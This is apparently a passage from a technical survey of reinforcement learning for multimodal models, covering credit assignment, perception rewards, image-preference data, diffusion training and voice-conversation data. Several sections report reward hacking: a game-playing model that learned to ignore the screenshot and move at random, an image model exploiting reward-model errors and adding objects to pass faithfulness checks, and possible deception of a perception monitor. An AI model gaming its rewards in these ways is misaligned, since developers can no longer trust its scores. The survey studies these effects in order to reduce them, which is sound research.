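| Answer | Times the model reports | Subtraction | Result | Reward | Advantage |
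|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:40 and 23:25 (correct) | Correct | 45 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 22:10 and 23:25 (misread) | Correct | 75 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 22:40 and 23:25 (correct) | Wrong, treats the times as 2325 − 2240 | 85 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 21:40 and 22:25 (wrong row) | Correct | 45 | 1 | +1 |

In the fourth step, GRPO divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, then multiplies this ratio by the token's advantage. Training increases the average of these products. Clipping limits how much the probabilities change. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at 50% brings no further benefit once it rises to 60% in answer 1 or falls to 40% in answer 2.

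Answers 2 and 3 get the same advantage, although answer 2 contains a misreading of the photograph and answer 3 contains an arithmetic mistake. The update makes the misreading in answer 4 more likely and the correct reading in answer 3 less likely. Over many prompts these errors in the update partly cancel out, because correct readings lead to correct answers more often than misreadings do. They cancel out less when a misreading has a good chance of earning the reward anyway.

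### When guessing earns the reward

In *G1*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, to play simple games from screenshots. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles in one of four directions to merge equal ones. The model described the board and chose a direction, and it received a reward of 1 if any tiles merged and −1 if none did. Random moves score well in this game, averaging 701 points compared with 246 for the untrained model. During training, the model was often rewarded for moves that followed a completely wrong description of the board. By the end, it ignored the screenshot and moved at random, and its average score was 759.

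The same model and algorithm gave a very different result in Shisen-Sho, where the player has to give the coordinates of two matching tiles. A guess rarely works, so the model had to locate the tiles to earn a reward. Its descriptions changed from vague summaries to lists of shapes with exact positions. Its rewards rose only after this change, and its score went from 1.9 to 12.8.

The format of a question matters because a guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, while a guessed number or pair of coordinates almost never does. Developers can also remove questions that a model can answer from the wording alone. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes keeping only science and mathematics problems that require the image.

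### Rewards that check what the model perceived

A program can also check perception directly if it has a label for what is in the image or recording. For the position of an object, the usual measure compares the box the model predicts with the true box:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Suppose the true box around a bicycle is 40 pixels wide and 30 high, and the model predicts a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 30 = 900 square pixels. Together they cover 1,200 + 1,200 − 900 = 1,500, so the overlap is 900 / 1,500 = 0.6. For events in a video or recording, lengths of time replace areas. If a kettle boils from second 12 to second 20 and the model predicts 14 to 24, the intervals share 6 seconds and together cover 12, so the overlap is 0.5.

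Developers can use the overlap as the reward, or give a reward of 1 when the overlap passes a threshold such as 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For four boxes with overlaps of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the graded reward gives advantages of +1.53, +0.22, −0.65 and −1.09. The threshold reward gives +1.73 to the first box and −0.58 to each of the others. The graded reward is more useful early in training, when often no box passes the threshold and the threshold reward would provide no signal. But it cannot help if all four boxes miss the bicycle completely, because a near miss and a distant one both have zero overlap.

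For speech, the program can compare a transcript with the correct one by counting the wrong, missing and extra words and dividing by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the model writes "the train leaves from platform five" instead of "the train leaves from platform nine", one word in six is wrong and the reward is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Writing "a train" instead of "the train" would earn the same reward, though that mistake would do a traveller much less harm. For sound labels, a common score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's labels that are right and the share of the true labels that it found. A model that reports a dog, a siren and thunder in a recording of a dog, a siren and rain scores 0.67.

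In the timetable example, developers could ask the model to mark the row it used and add 0.5 to the reward for the right row. The four rewards become 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the advantages become +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and +0.30. Answer 4, which was right by luck, is now reinforced much less than answer 1. Answers 2 and 3 still get the same advantage because both marked the right row, and the mark doesn't show that answer 2 misread a digit. The reward also can't ensure that the model uses the row it marks, so a policy could learn to mark the right row and then guess the time.

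Better perception doesn't always lead to better answers. In the tile-matching game Shisen-Sho, Chen and colleagues tested an extra reward that the model earned only when it described the whole board correctly. The model's descriptions became more accurate with or without this reward. They improved faster with it, but the model's game rewards were no higher. The researchers suggest that this is because a player needs to recognise only two matching tiles.

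### Directing credit to the words that depend on the image

Labels for boxes and times are expensive except in games, where the program already stores the state of the board. Several methods instead keep the final-answer reward and change how GRPO divides it among the tokens of a response.

#### Penalising misread details

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, Perceval, to find the mistakes. Perceval is a process reward model, meaning that it evaluates the steps of a response as well as its result. It checks each claim about the image against the image itself and lists the exact phrases that are wrong. To train it, the researchers collected responses from Qwen2.5-VL, mostly to questions about small objects in large photographs, and had a strong model such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the errors.

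During reinforcement learning, the tokens in a flagged phrase get a lower advantage:

adjusted advantage = advantage − α × |advantage|

The team set α to 0.1. If Perceval detects that answer 4 used the wrong row, the tokens for "21:40" get +0.9 instead of +1. A misread time in a wrong answer gets −1.1. The penalty is small, so training still makes a misreading more likely if it led to the right answer, though slightly less than it would without the penalty.

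With a stronger penalty, α = 0.3, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% on V*, a test of 191 detailed photographs, below the 80.1% it reached with ordinary GRPO. Min and colleagues think the stronger penalty lowered the score because the flagged phrases include harmless words such as articles and prepositions. With α at 0.1, the model scored 83.2%, six more correct answers than with GRPO. The team compared penalty strengths on some of the benchmarks used for its main results, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

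The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on V* rose from 84.3% to 86.4%. Both models also gained about three points on MathVision, a set of competition problems with figures, even though the team used Perceval only for perception questions and trained on mathematics with ordinary GRPO. A few scores fell by less than a point, including the larger model's score on charts.

The share of responses that Perceval flagged fell at first and then levelled off. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy did not learn to deceive Perceval, since they would expect a deceptive policy to keep lowering the share. But Perceval only flags errors it can detect, so a policy that shifted towards errors it misses could produce the same curve.

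Perceval can also correct answers after training. It cuts off a response just before the first wrong claim, and the policy continues from there. With up to 16 rounds of this, the smaller model reached 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16 complete answers.

#### Training only on image-dependent tokens

Most words in a response would be the same whatever the picture showed. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, published at ICLR 2026, measure how much each token depends on the image. Their method, VPPO, computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens twice, once with the true image and once with a masked one, and takes the KL divergence between them:

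dependence = Σ p(with image) × log( p(with image) / p(with masked image) )

Suppose the policy has written "the last train leaves at 22:" and gives "40" a probability of 90% with the photograph and 10% without it. If all other continuations count as one alternative, the dependence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or 1.76. For a word like "the", with a probability of 95% with the photograph and 94% without it, the dependence is about 0.001. On a set of geometry and mathematics problems, the average dependence over whole responses was 0.09, and numbers and geometric terms had some of the highest values.

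VPPO then trains on only the 40% of tokens in each response that depend most on the image, and gives a larger advantage to responses whose tokens depend more on it on average. The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups of responses with equal rewards and allows larger increases in probability.

| Training | Average accuracy |
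|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
| GRPO | 53.1% |
| GRPO with VPPO | 54.8% |
| DAPO | 55.0% |
| DAPO with VPPO | 57.5% |
| DAPO on a random 40% of tokens | 54.8% |
| DAPO on the 40% of tokens the model was least sure of | 55.7% |
| DAPO on the 40% most dependent on the image | 57.1% |

Most of the paper's headline 19.2-point improvement over the untrained model comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. VPPO adds 1.7 points to GRPO and 2.5 to DAPO, and with a 32-billion-parameter model it adds 1.1 to DAPO. Training on a random selection of tokens did slightly worse than training on all of them, so using fewer tokens doesn't explain the gain.

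However, a token can depend heavily on the image and still be wrong. The "21:40" in answer 4 comes from the photograph, so VPPO would probably select and reinforce it. In answer 3, VPPO would concentrate the penalty on tokens such as the correctly read "22:40", even though the mistake was in the subtraction.

#### Relating visual tokens to the outcome

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, set out to solve this problem. Visual affinity is the similarity between the model's internal state at a token and its representation of the image. They found that the responses with the highest affinity were not the most likely to be correct. Their method, OVC, uses affinity only to the extent that it differs between better and worse responses:

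1. For each token, it computes the similarity to the image minus the similarity to the text of the prompt, because some states resemble both.
2. It combines this number with other features of the model's state, which count for more when the model gave the token a low probability.
3. It computes average features for tokens from responses with positive advantages, and separately for those with negative advantages.
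4. It gives a token more weight if it resembles the average for its own side, and less if it resembles the other side.

The weights are always positive and average 1 over the batch, so they change the size of a token's advantage but never its sign. If tokens like the correctly read "22:40" occur mostly in successful responses, the one in answer 3 gets a smaller penalty. If visual affinity is equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses, it has no direct effect on the weights. OVC needs no judge model, but it relies on patterns across the batch and does not check whether any particular reading is correct.

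Han and colleagues compared OVC with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole response, and with other ways to distribute credit. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GSPO | DelTA | VPPO | OVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 55.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 58.7% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 59.2% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 67.5% | 68.9% | not tested | not tested | 70.8% |

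OVC gained between 1.9 and 2.4 points over GSPO. DelTA, which reweights tokens without any visual measure, achieved about half of that gain on the two smaller models, so some of the benefit comes from distributing credit more finely, regardless of vision. The visual part also matters. On four of the benchmarks, OVC raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 60.4% to 62.7%, but only to 60.5% without the affinity measure. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered accuracy to 59.9%, below GSPO.

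VPPO did much worse here than in its own paper, with almost no gain over GSPO on the smallest model and 1.3 points on the next. Han and colleagues used newer models that had already gone through more post-training, so this isn't an exact repeat of the original experiment, but it suggests that gains measured on Qwen2.5-VL may shrink on stronger models. They tested each trained model with four random seeds, which averages out luck in sampling answers but not differences between training runs.

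Gains of this size are typical. *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an earlier method that identifies important regions of the image and shifts credit towards the paragraphs that relate to them. On five chart benchmarks, it raised GRPO's scores by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

### Transfer between text and images

*Kimi K2.5* reports that reinforcement learning on images improved answers to questions without any. The model had learned from text and images together in pretraining. The team then fine-tuned it on text alone, which it calls zero-vision SFT. Some of these text examples taught the model to handle images by writing Python code, for instance to count objects or estimate their size. After this stage, the model still sometimes ignored images. Reinforcement learning on locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents,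 and solving problems with figures made its use of images more reliable. Its scores on three text benchmarks also rose:

| Benchmark | Before visual reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

Training on images did not harm these text skills. It is less clear whether the images caused the improvement, because more reinforcement learning of any kind might have raised the scores. Testing this would require a run of the same length on text problems. The Kimi team thinks visual training made the model less uncertain on text questions that resemble visual tasks, such as counting and extracting structured information.

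The team also reports that adding visual examples to the fine-tuning stage made the model much worse at visual tasks with tools, possibly because good visual examples were scarce. Microsoft's *Mage-VL* (2026) tests this idea on a smaller scale. Two versions of a model began with the same image and text data. One was then given standard fine-tuning on visual instructions, while the other was trained on a similar amount of text about mathematics and code instead. Both finished with the same kind of reinforcement learning on multimodal problems.

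| Benchmarks | Visual fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Text instead, before reinforcement learning | Text instead, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image questions (9) | 63.7% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| Reasoning (9) | 33.4% | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Text in images and charts (4) | 49.9% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| Diagrams and counting (2) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 56.9% |
| All 24 | 49.0% | 48.4% | 54.3% |

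The version without visual fine-tuning scored higher on 19 of the 24 benchmarks and reached its best result in about half as many training steps. Before reinforcement learning, it already nearly matched the other version's final results. But it was also trained on mathematics and code, while the other version got visual instructions, so the large gain in reasoning could come from the mathematics and code rather than from leaving out the images. Training a third version on all three would help settle this.

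The results on everyday photographs are also less favourable. On RealWorldQA, which includes many pictures taken from vehicles, the version without visual fine-tuning scored 55.7%, down from 59.1% before reinforcement learning, while the version with visual fine-tuning scored 62.7%. Microsoft's released Mage-VL model had visual fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, so these results come from a separate experiment.

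Fine-tuning a model on accurate visual examples before reinforcement learning can help when the model lacks the skill. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the true state of each game board, collected 1,000 of its responses per game, and fine-tuned their model on these responses and the correct board descriptions. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 1,070 in the game 2048, compared with 759 without the fine-tuning. In Swap, a tile-swapping game in which the untrained model almost never earned a reward, it scored 0.78 instead of 0.05. Both the board descriptions and Claude's reasoning about the moves contributed to these gains.

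### Video, and the cost of long inputs

For video, the policy may also have to learn which frames to look at. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, trained PyVision-Video, a 7-billion-parameter model that starts with no frames. It writes Python code to select and fetch frames, examines them, and can fetch more before it answers. If the question is about what an actor does in the second half of a clip, the model can skip the first half.

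Earlier work had found that models trained in this way gradually stop using their tools. Zhao and colleagues therefore pay for each use, but only if the answer is correct:

reward = 1 + 0.1 × number of tool calls for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

As a side effect, this bonus can penalize correct answers that use few calls. If four correct answers use one, three, five and five calls, their rewards are 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.5. The mean is 1.35, so the answer with one call gets a negative advantage. To make such cases rarer, the team generates more groups of answers than it needs and keeps those with the largest spread in rewards, which usually contain both right and wrong answers.

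The team first fine-tuned the model on 44,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning on 15,000 questions about spatial relationships. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning in video, it scored 44.0%. The original Qwen2.5-VL scored 36.7% according to the paper's results table, or 38.0% according to its introduction. Most of the improvement came from a few kinds of question. Accuracy on questions about the order in which objects appear rose from 34.1% to 58.6%, while accuracy on route planning fell from 29.9% to 26.3%. The comparison covers both training stages, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

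Written reasoning alone barely improved the score on this test. Video-R1, which also used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL but reasons only in text, scored 37.1%, compared with 36.7% in the table for the original model. Video-R1 and PyVision-Video were trained on different data, so frame selection may not explain the whole gap between them.

Fetching frames on demand also saves computation. PyVision-Video used about 5,000 visual tokens per question on average, compared with 45,000 for Qwen2.5-VL. Reinforcement learning multiplies this difference because the policy generates several answers to each prompt. Suppose it generates eight answers of 500 tokens, and the training step processes the full prompt with each one. With 45,000 visual tokens, the total is 8 × 45,500 = 364,000 tokens, only 4,000 of which the policy generated. With 5,000 visual tokens, the total is 44,000. The difference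 is larger for attention, the part of the computation that compares each token with all earlier ones. It grows roughly with the square of the length, so the longer input would require about 68 times as much.

Speech is much cheaper. At the 6.25 tokens a second that Qwen3.5-Omni uses, a ten-minute recording takes 3,750 tokens, and eight copies take 30,000.

Methods that redistribute credit require extra computation. VPPO processes every response again with a masked image. OVC's extra calculations took 189 of the 3,663 seconds in a training step, or about 5%.

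Developers can also compress the video before it reaches the language model, so that it takes fewer tokens. Kimi K2.5 averages the visual features of every four consecutive frames, which cuts the number of tokens to a quarter. Mage-VL keeps some frames whole and, for the frames between them, only the patches with the most movement or change. This reduces a 64-frame clip from 16,384 tokens to 4,096. Either method may remove a detail the answer depends on, such as a brief flash that disappears when the model averages four frames.

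Much of the computation is also wasted when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all eight answers will be right in 43% of groups. If it is right only 5% of the time, all eight will be wrong in 66% of groups. Filtering out these groups, as Zhao and colleagues do, saves the computation for the training step, but only after the policy has processed the video and generated its answers.

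## Preferences over generated images, video and sound

A request for a country road in an Impressionist style has many good answers, such as one with a woman walking and another with a field of flowers, so there is no single correct picture to compare a result with. People choosing between pictures weigh colour, composition, style and fit to the request, and they may weigh these differently. A program can check parts of a request, for example by reading the lettering on a sign or counting objects, but it can't check whether a painting is attractive or a soundtrack suits a scene. Developers therefore depend on preferences more for generated media than for questions about images. But *Omni-Reward* points out that existing preference data rarely cover video and audio.

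### Choices people make while using an image generator

People who use image generators often make several versions and keep the best. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected training data from this habit. Users of its web app typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and this continued until the user changed the prompt. In total, 6,394 people made 968,965 choices across 66,798 prompts.

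The researchers found these users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The users agreed to share their data and, unlike paid raters, wanted the pictures for themselves. The app banned people who judged implausibly fast.

Kirstain and colleagues used 584,000 of the choices to train a reward model called PickScore, which converts the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. PickScore agreed with users 70.5% of the time. Friends and colleagues of the researchers agreed with them 68.0% of the time, and guessing gets 56.8% because the scoring gives half a point when only one side calls a tie. The human figure is low partly because an outsider doesn't know what the user had in mind. PickScore sometimes chose the prettier image over the one that followed the prompt.

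Researchers still train on this data. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a later version with 851,293 pairs, although the images come from models from 2023 or earlier. The pairs are also spread unevenly across prompts. *HPSv3* (2025) warns that data sets of this kind often attach more than 100 images to one prompt, which can harm training. Kirstain and colleagues reduced the problem by giving less weight to pairs from prompts that occur often.

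#### Arena's five million votes

Arena, a company that ranks AI models by public vote, now collects such choices on a larger scale. Visitors compare two images without knowing which models made them. By 5 June 2026, it had collected 5.4 million votes on 70 image models (Arena, 2026).

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arena uses human votes to train image models. The team filtered out votes from careless voters and votes on poor prompts, which left about 5 million from April 2025 to June 2026. They used these votes and the Bradley-Terry loss to train a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model as a reward model that scores images. Training the reward model on more votes improved the resulting image model, but with diminishing returns. An AI judge preferred that image model to the original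 in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had learned from 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, and 64.2% with the full set.

Arena's accounts of this data describe what voters ask for but not their age, country or occupation. Arena sorted the prompts into seven overlapping categories and found that about 43% were for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% were for 3D work. It also removed about 15% of prompts as noise, including requests for a résumé or a video. Ban and colleagues filtered more strictly for reinforcement learning, dropping short prompts and those not in English. The remaining 10,000 over-represent people who write detailed descriptions in English.

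A vote also doesn't record the voter's reason. A tie can mean two good images or two bad ones, as Arena points out, and pooling votes combines the preferences of people with different tastes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the anonymous user labels in Pick-a-Pic to learn separate preferences for 631 of its most active users. This requires a long voting record for each person, which most visitors don't have.

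### Training a model that removes noise in steps

Flow models and diffusion models both turn random noise into a picture in steps, but a flow model does so by predicting a velocity. This is the direction and rate at which each value in the picture should change. Developers train both kinds of model by adding noise to a known image and penalising the squared error of the model's prediction.

DPO needs the probability of the finished image. For a diffusion model, that would mean adding up every possible path from noise to that image. In 2023, Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced **Diffusion-DPO**, which uses the prediction error instead. Training takes a preference pair, adds the same amount of noise to both images, and compares the errors of the current model with those of the starting model:

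loss = −log σ( κ × [ gain on chosen − gain on rejected ] )

The gain is the starting model's error minus the current model's error, and κ plays the role of β in ordinary DPO. Suppose both errors start at 0.20. Training then lowers the error on the chosen image to 0.19 and raises it on the rejected one to 0.21, so the gains are +0.01 and −0.01. With κ at 50, the loss falls from 0.69 to −log σ(1), or 0.31. As in ordinary DPO, the loss can also fall when the model gets worse at both images, as long as its error rises more on the rejected one.

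Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of images, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on new images it generates. This is difficult with flow models because the prompt and initial noise determine every later step, so no step has a probability that training could raise or lower. **Flow-GRPO** (2025) adds fresh noise at each step and adjusts the velocity to keep the overall distribution of images the same. Each step is then a random draw from a bell curve around the model's prediction, and its probability is easy to compute. The rest is ordinary GRPO, with every step receiving the advantage of its finished image.

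This creates a credit assignment problem, because a step that set up a good layout gets the same advantage as a later step that drew a hand badly. A follow-up method, TempFlow-GRPO, weights each step by its noise level.

Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT, which needs no step probabilities. It adds noise to the policy's finished images and trains on them again, with a weight r between 0 and 1 that depends on the reward. An image with an average reward for its prompt gets 0.5. With the setting they chose, the loss is:

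loss = r × (new prediction − target)² + (1 − r) × (mirrored prediction − target)²

The mirrored prediction is as far from the old prediction as the new one is, but on the opposite side. Suppose the old model predicted 0.5 for one value and the target is 0.6. If r is 1, the loss is lowest when the new prediction is 0.6. If r is 0, the loss is lowest at 0.4, so the model moves away from the image. If r is 0.5, the prediction stays at 0.5.

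### When the reward rises and the images get worse

When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an open flow model, on a preference reward alone, its reward kept rising as it exploited the reward model's errors. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the trained model's images with the original model's on 1,000 prompts. At its best point in training, the model won 50.7% of comparisons when trained with Arena's reward model and 46.1% when trained with PickScore. In both runs, its images left out more and more of what was in the prompts. Ideogram 4, another open model, did much worse, winning 26.6% and 33.4%.

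These figures come from AI judges, which don't fully agree. GPT-5.4 gave FLUX.2-dev 41.7% with Arena's reward model and 51.7% with PickScore, so by its judgments only Arena's reward model made the model worse.

The likely cause is that a single score lets gains in beauty make up for missing objects. Ban and colleagues therefore added a faithfulness reward. A language model turned each training prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, a vision-language model answered them for every generated image, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. If the prompt asks for a red bicycle and the image shows no bicycle, the question about its colour also counts as a "no".

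This led the policy to insert extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. Given a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A further reward penalises unrequested additions, but only for prompts that a classifier labels as strict, such as a spaceship "with no background". When the penalty was applied to every prompt, it also removed harmless background detail.

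The team then examined 205 failures of the improved model and found two recurring faults. The model added unrequested, garbled writing, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator. The team built detectors for both faults and used them as vetoes, with no extra reward for avoiding a fault. If a detector finds a fault, a preference reward of +1.5 becomes 0, while one of −0.5 stays the same.

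The table shows how often two AI judges preferred each trained FLUX.2-dev to the original, using Arena's reward model wherever the reward includes preference:

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Also penalising additions, on all prompts | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Also penalising additions, on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
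| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Combining preference with faithfulness had a large benefit with both judges, but their results differ for the later additions. With GPT-5.4 as judge, these made almost no difference here, though the strict-prompt penalty gave a clear gain with PickScore. The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but when the team instead rewarded the policy for passing the detectors, its win rate with Gemini as judge fell to 52.6%. All the results come from single training runs, and the team chose the best point in each run using the same prompts.

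Human votes support the recipe as a whole. In blind comparisons on Arena's site, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 without vetoes and to 1,202 with averaged weights. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of comparisons. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, or about 53%. But the team submitted only the repaired models for voting, so the evidence that preference-only training made images worse comes from AI judges. The reward model's training data also came from Arena's site, and people elsewhere might judge differently.

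*Strong Reward Only* finds that training on several reward models does not inherently prevent this kind of exploitation, and that the result depends on how reliable those models are. This fits Ban and colleagues' results, in which an earlier recipe that combined three public image scores with checks of objects and lettering won only 29.0% of comparisons against the original FLUX.2-dev. *Calibrated Multi Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) selects training images without adding scores together. Its chosen images are ones that no other candidate beats on every reward, and its rejected images come from the opposite extreme.

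### Judging picture and sound together

A clip can fail even when its picture and soundtrack are both good, for example if a door slams on screen and the soundtrack has a dog's bark at exactly that moment. Scoring the picture and the sound separately would not detect the mismatch, and neither would a synchronisation score that measures only timing.

In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) therefore collected preferences about whole clips. Raters compared 9,146 pairs. The two clips in each pair came from the same model and prompt but different random seeds, so they were similar in quality. Raters chose the better clip and marked which of five aspects had decided their choice: match to the prompt, consistency between picture and sound, audio quality, video quality, or completeness and coherence.

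The team trained a generative reward model on these judgements in three stages:

1. It imitated critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro of 4,390 easy pairs, in which one clip was usually much better. Gemini had agreed with people on 80% of such pairs in a small trial.
2. It imitated critiques of the similar pairs, on which Gemini agreed with people only 60% of the time. The team kept the 4,436 critiques that matched both the rater's choice and the reasons for it.
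3. It practised with GRPO. Half the reward was for the right verdict and half for scoring the better clip higher on the aspects the rater had marked.

If a rater preferred a clip for its audio quality and consistency, and the model chose the same clip but scored only its audio higher, the reward would be ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75. This discourages the model from guessing the right clip for the wrong reasons.

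The team tested the result, VA-Judger, on 1,150 new pairs, including 500 from commercial models absent from its training. The table gives agreement with human choices:

| Judge | Easy pairs | Similar pairs | Commercial models | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio quality (Audiobox Aesthetics) | 58.5% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 50.4% |
| Video quality (VideoAlign) | 62.3% | 53.2% | 48.4% | 54.3% |
| Synchronisation (SynchFormer) | 61.5% | 46.8% | 48.2% | 52.5% |
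| Seven separate measures combined | 67.0% | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| Match between sound and prompt (CLAP) | 51.3% | 52.0% | 66.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni before training | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| VA-Judger | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

Combining seven separate measures helped little, as one would expect if people respond to how picture and sound fit together. CLAP did slightly better than VA-Judger on the commercial clips, an exception to the paper's claim that VA-Judger beats the automatic measures on unfamiliar models. CLAP was not one of the seven combined measures and appears only in the appendix.

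Huang and colleagues then used VA-Judger to train LTX-2, an open model that generates video with sound. They compared the result with the original LTX-2 and a version trained with OmniNFT, an earlier method that uses separate rewards, including one for synchronisation. Twenty adults watched clips from all three versions for 200 prompts and picked the best. They chose the VA-Judger version 62.3% of the time, the OmniNFT version 27.6% and the original 10.1%.

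OmniNFT had the lowest synchronisation error, at 0.23 compared with 0.43 for the original. The VA-Judger version had an error of 0.59, worse than before training, yet people liked it most. The researchers suggest that OmniNFT may have over-optimised the synchronisation measure. People still preferred OmniNFT's clips to the original's, but the improvement was smaller than with VA-Judger's broader reward. VA-Judger's clips may also have a real timing fault that viewers accepted because the pictures and sound were better.

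### Separate credit for text and image tokens

In the LTX-2 experiment, the audio score trained only the part of the model that makes sound, and the video score only the part that makes pictures. The three other scores trained both. *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (Kim, Takida and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar separation in models that produce both images and text. These models learn to fill in hidden tokens. To solve a problem, they first edit the picture, perhaps by drawing an arrow on a map, and then reason in text.

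The model earns one reward for an edited image that resembles a reference picture and another for text that gives the right answer in the right format. With joint credit, every token receives the combined reward. If the model draws the right arrow but then makes an arithmetic mistake, the low combined reward can also make it less likely to draw that arrow. With separate credit, the image reward applies only to image tokens and the text reward only to text tokens.

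Separate credit raised the average accuracy of one model, LaViDa-O, over six benchmarks from 41.2% to 45.8%, a gain of 4.6 points that the paper's abstract reports as a relative improvement of 11.2%. Most of the gain came from CVBench, a test of visual perception, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 64.3%. The average gain on the other five was 1.5 points. A second model, MMaDA-Parallel, gained 1.3 points over all six.

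In the separate method, Kim and colleagues also hide the later text during the image update. In ordinary training, the model may see parts of that text while it fills in the image, although in actual use the text doesn't exist yet. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing this mismatch. A drawback of separate credit is that the image tokens no longer get any reward for helping the model reach the right answer, so a drawing that resembles the reference but misleads the later reasoning still gets its full image reward.

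## Preference pairs from recorded voice conversations

In a live voice conversation, the model has to choose its words while the other person may still be talking, whereas a generated picture or clip is finished before anyone judges it. A spoken reply with the right words can fail because it comes two seconds late. Recordings of live conversations contain many such failures, but the failures aren't labeled. To learn from these recordings, a model needs a way to represent two people talking at once.

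### A conversation as parallel streams

Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, describe an open speech model of that name from the research lab Kyutai. Moshi is full-duplex, so it can listen while it talks. It divides a conversation into steps of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 a second, and represents each step with 17 tokens:

- eight tokens for the user's audio;
- eight tokens for Moshi's own audio;
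- one text token for the words Moshi is saying.

In each set of eight, the first token carries most of the information about what the speaker says, and the others add detail such as the sound of the voice. Moshi predicts its text token before its audio tokens, which makes its speech more coherent. Text takes fewer tokens than audio, so padding tokens fill the gaps between words. Padding makes up about 65% of the text stream in English conversation. A special token marks the end of the padding, just before the next word.

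Suppose a cook says "What's next... the sauce?" and Moshi starts to answer during the pause. The streams might look like this:

| Time | Cook's audio | Moshi's text | Moshi's audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | "next" | padding | near silence |
| 0.08 s | end of "next" | end of padding | near silence |
| 0.16 s | pause | "Add" | start of "Add" |
| 0.24 s | "the" | padding | "Add" |
| 0.32 s | start of "sauce" | end of padding | end of "Add" |
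| 0.40 s | "sauce" | "the" | "the" |

The audio streams in recorded voice conversations don't mark where one turn ends and the next begins. Overlaps are common, taking up 10% to 20% of speaking time between people. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of timing, from clean handovers to long stretches of simultaneous speech and silence on both sides. A turn-based model waits for the user to finish a turn, whereas a full-duplex model such as the one in *D2* (2026) processes short chunks of audio and either speaks or stays silent during each one. According to *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026), the newer voice model GPT-Live has an architecture similar to Moshi's.

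The lack of turns is a problem for preference learning because DPO needs a prompt and two responses to it. In a text chat, the prompt ends when the user presses Enter, but in a recording, someone has to choose where the context stops and the reply starts. In the example, that choice determines whether "Add the..." counts as a quick answer or an interruption.

### From a conversation to a preference pair

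In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML conference, the team built preference pairs from live conversations with Moshi:

1. People talked to Moshi about anything they liked. The team asked them only not to share personal or sensitive information.
2. A speech recognition model transcribed both sides and recorded the time of every word. The team then deleted the users' audio to protect their privacy.
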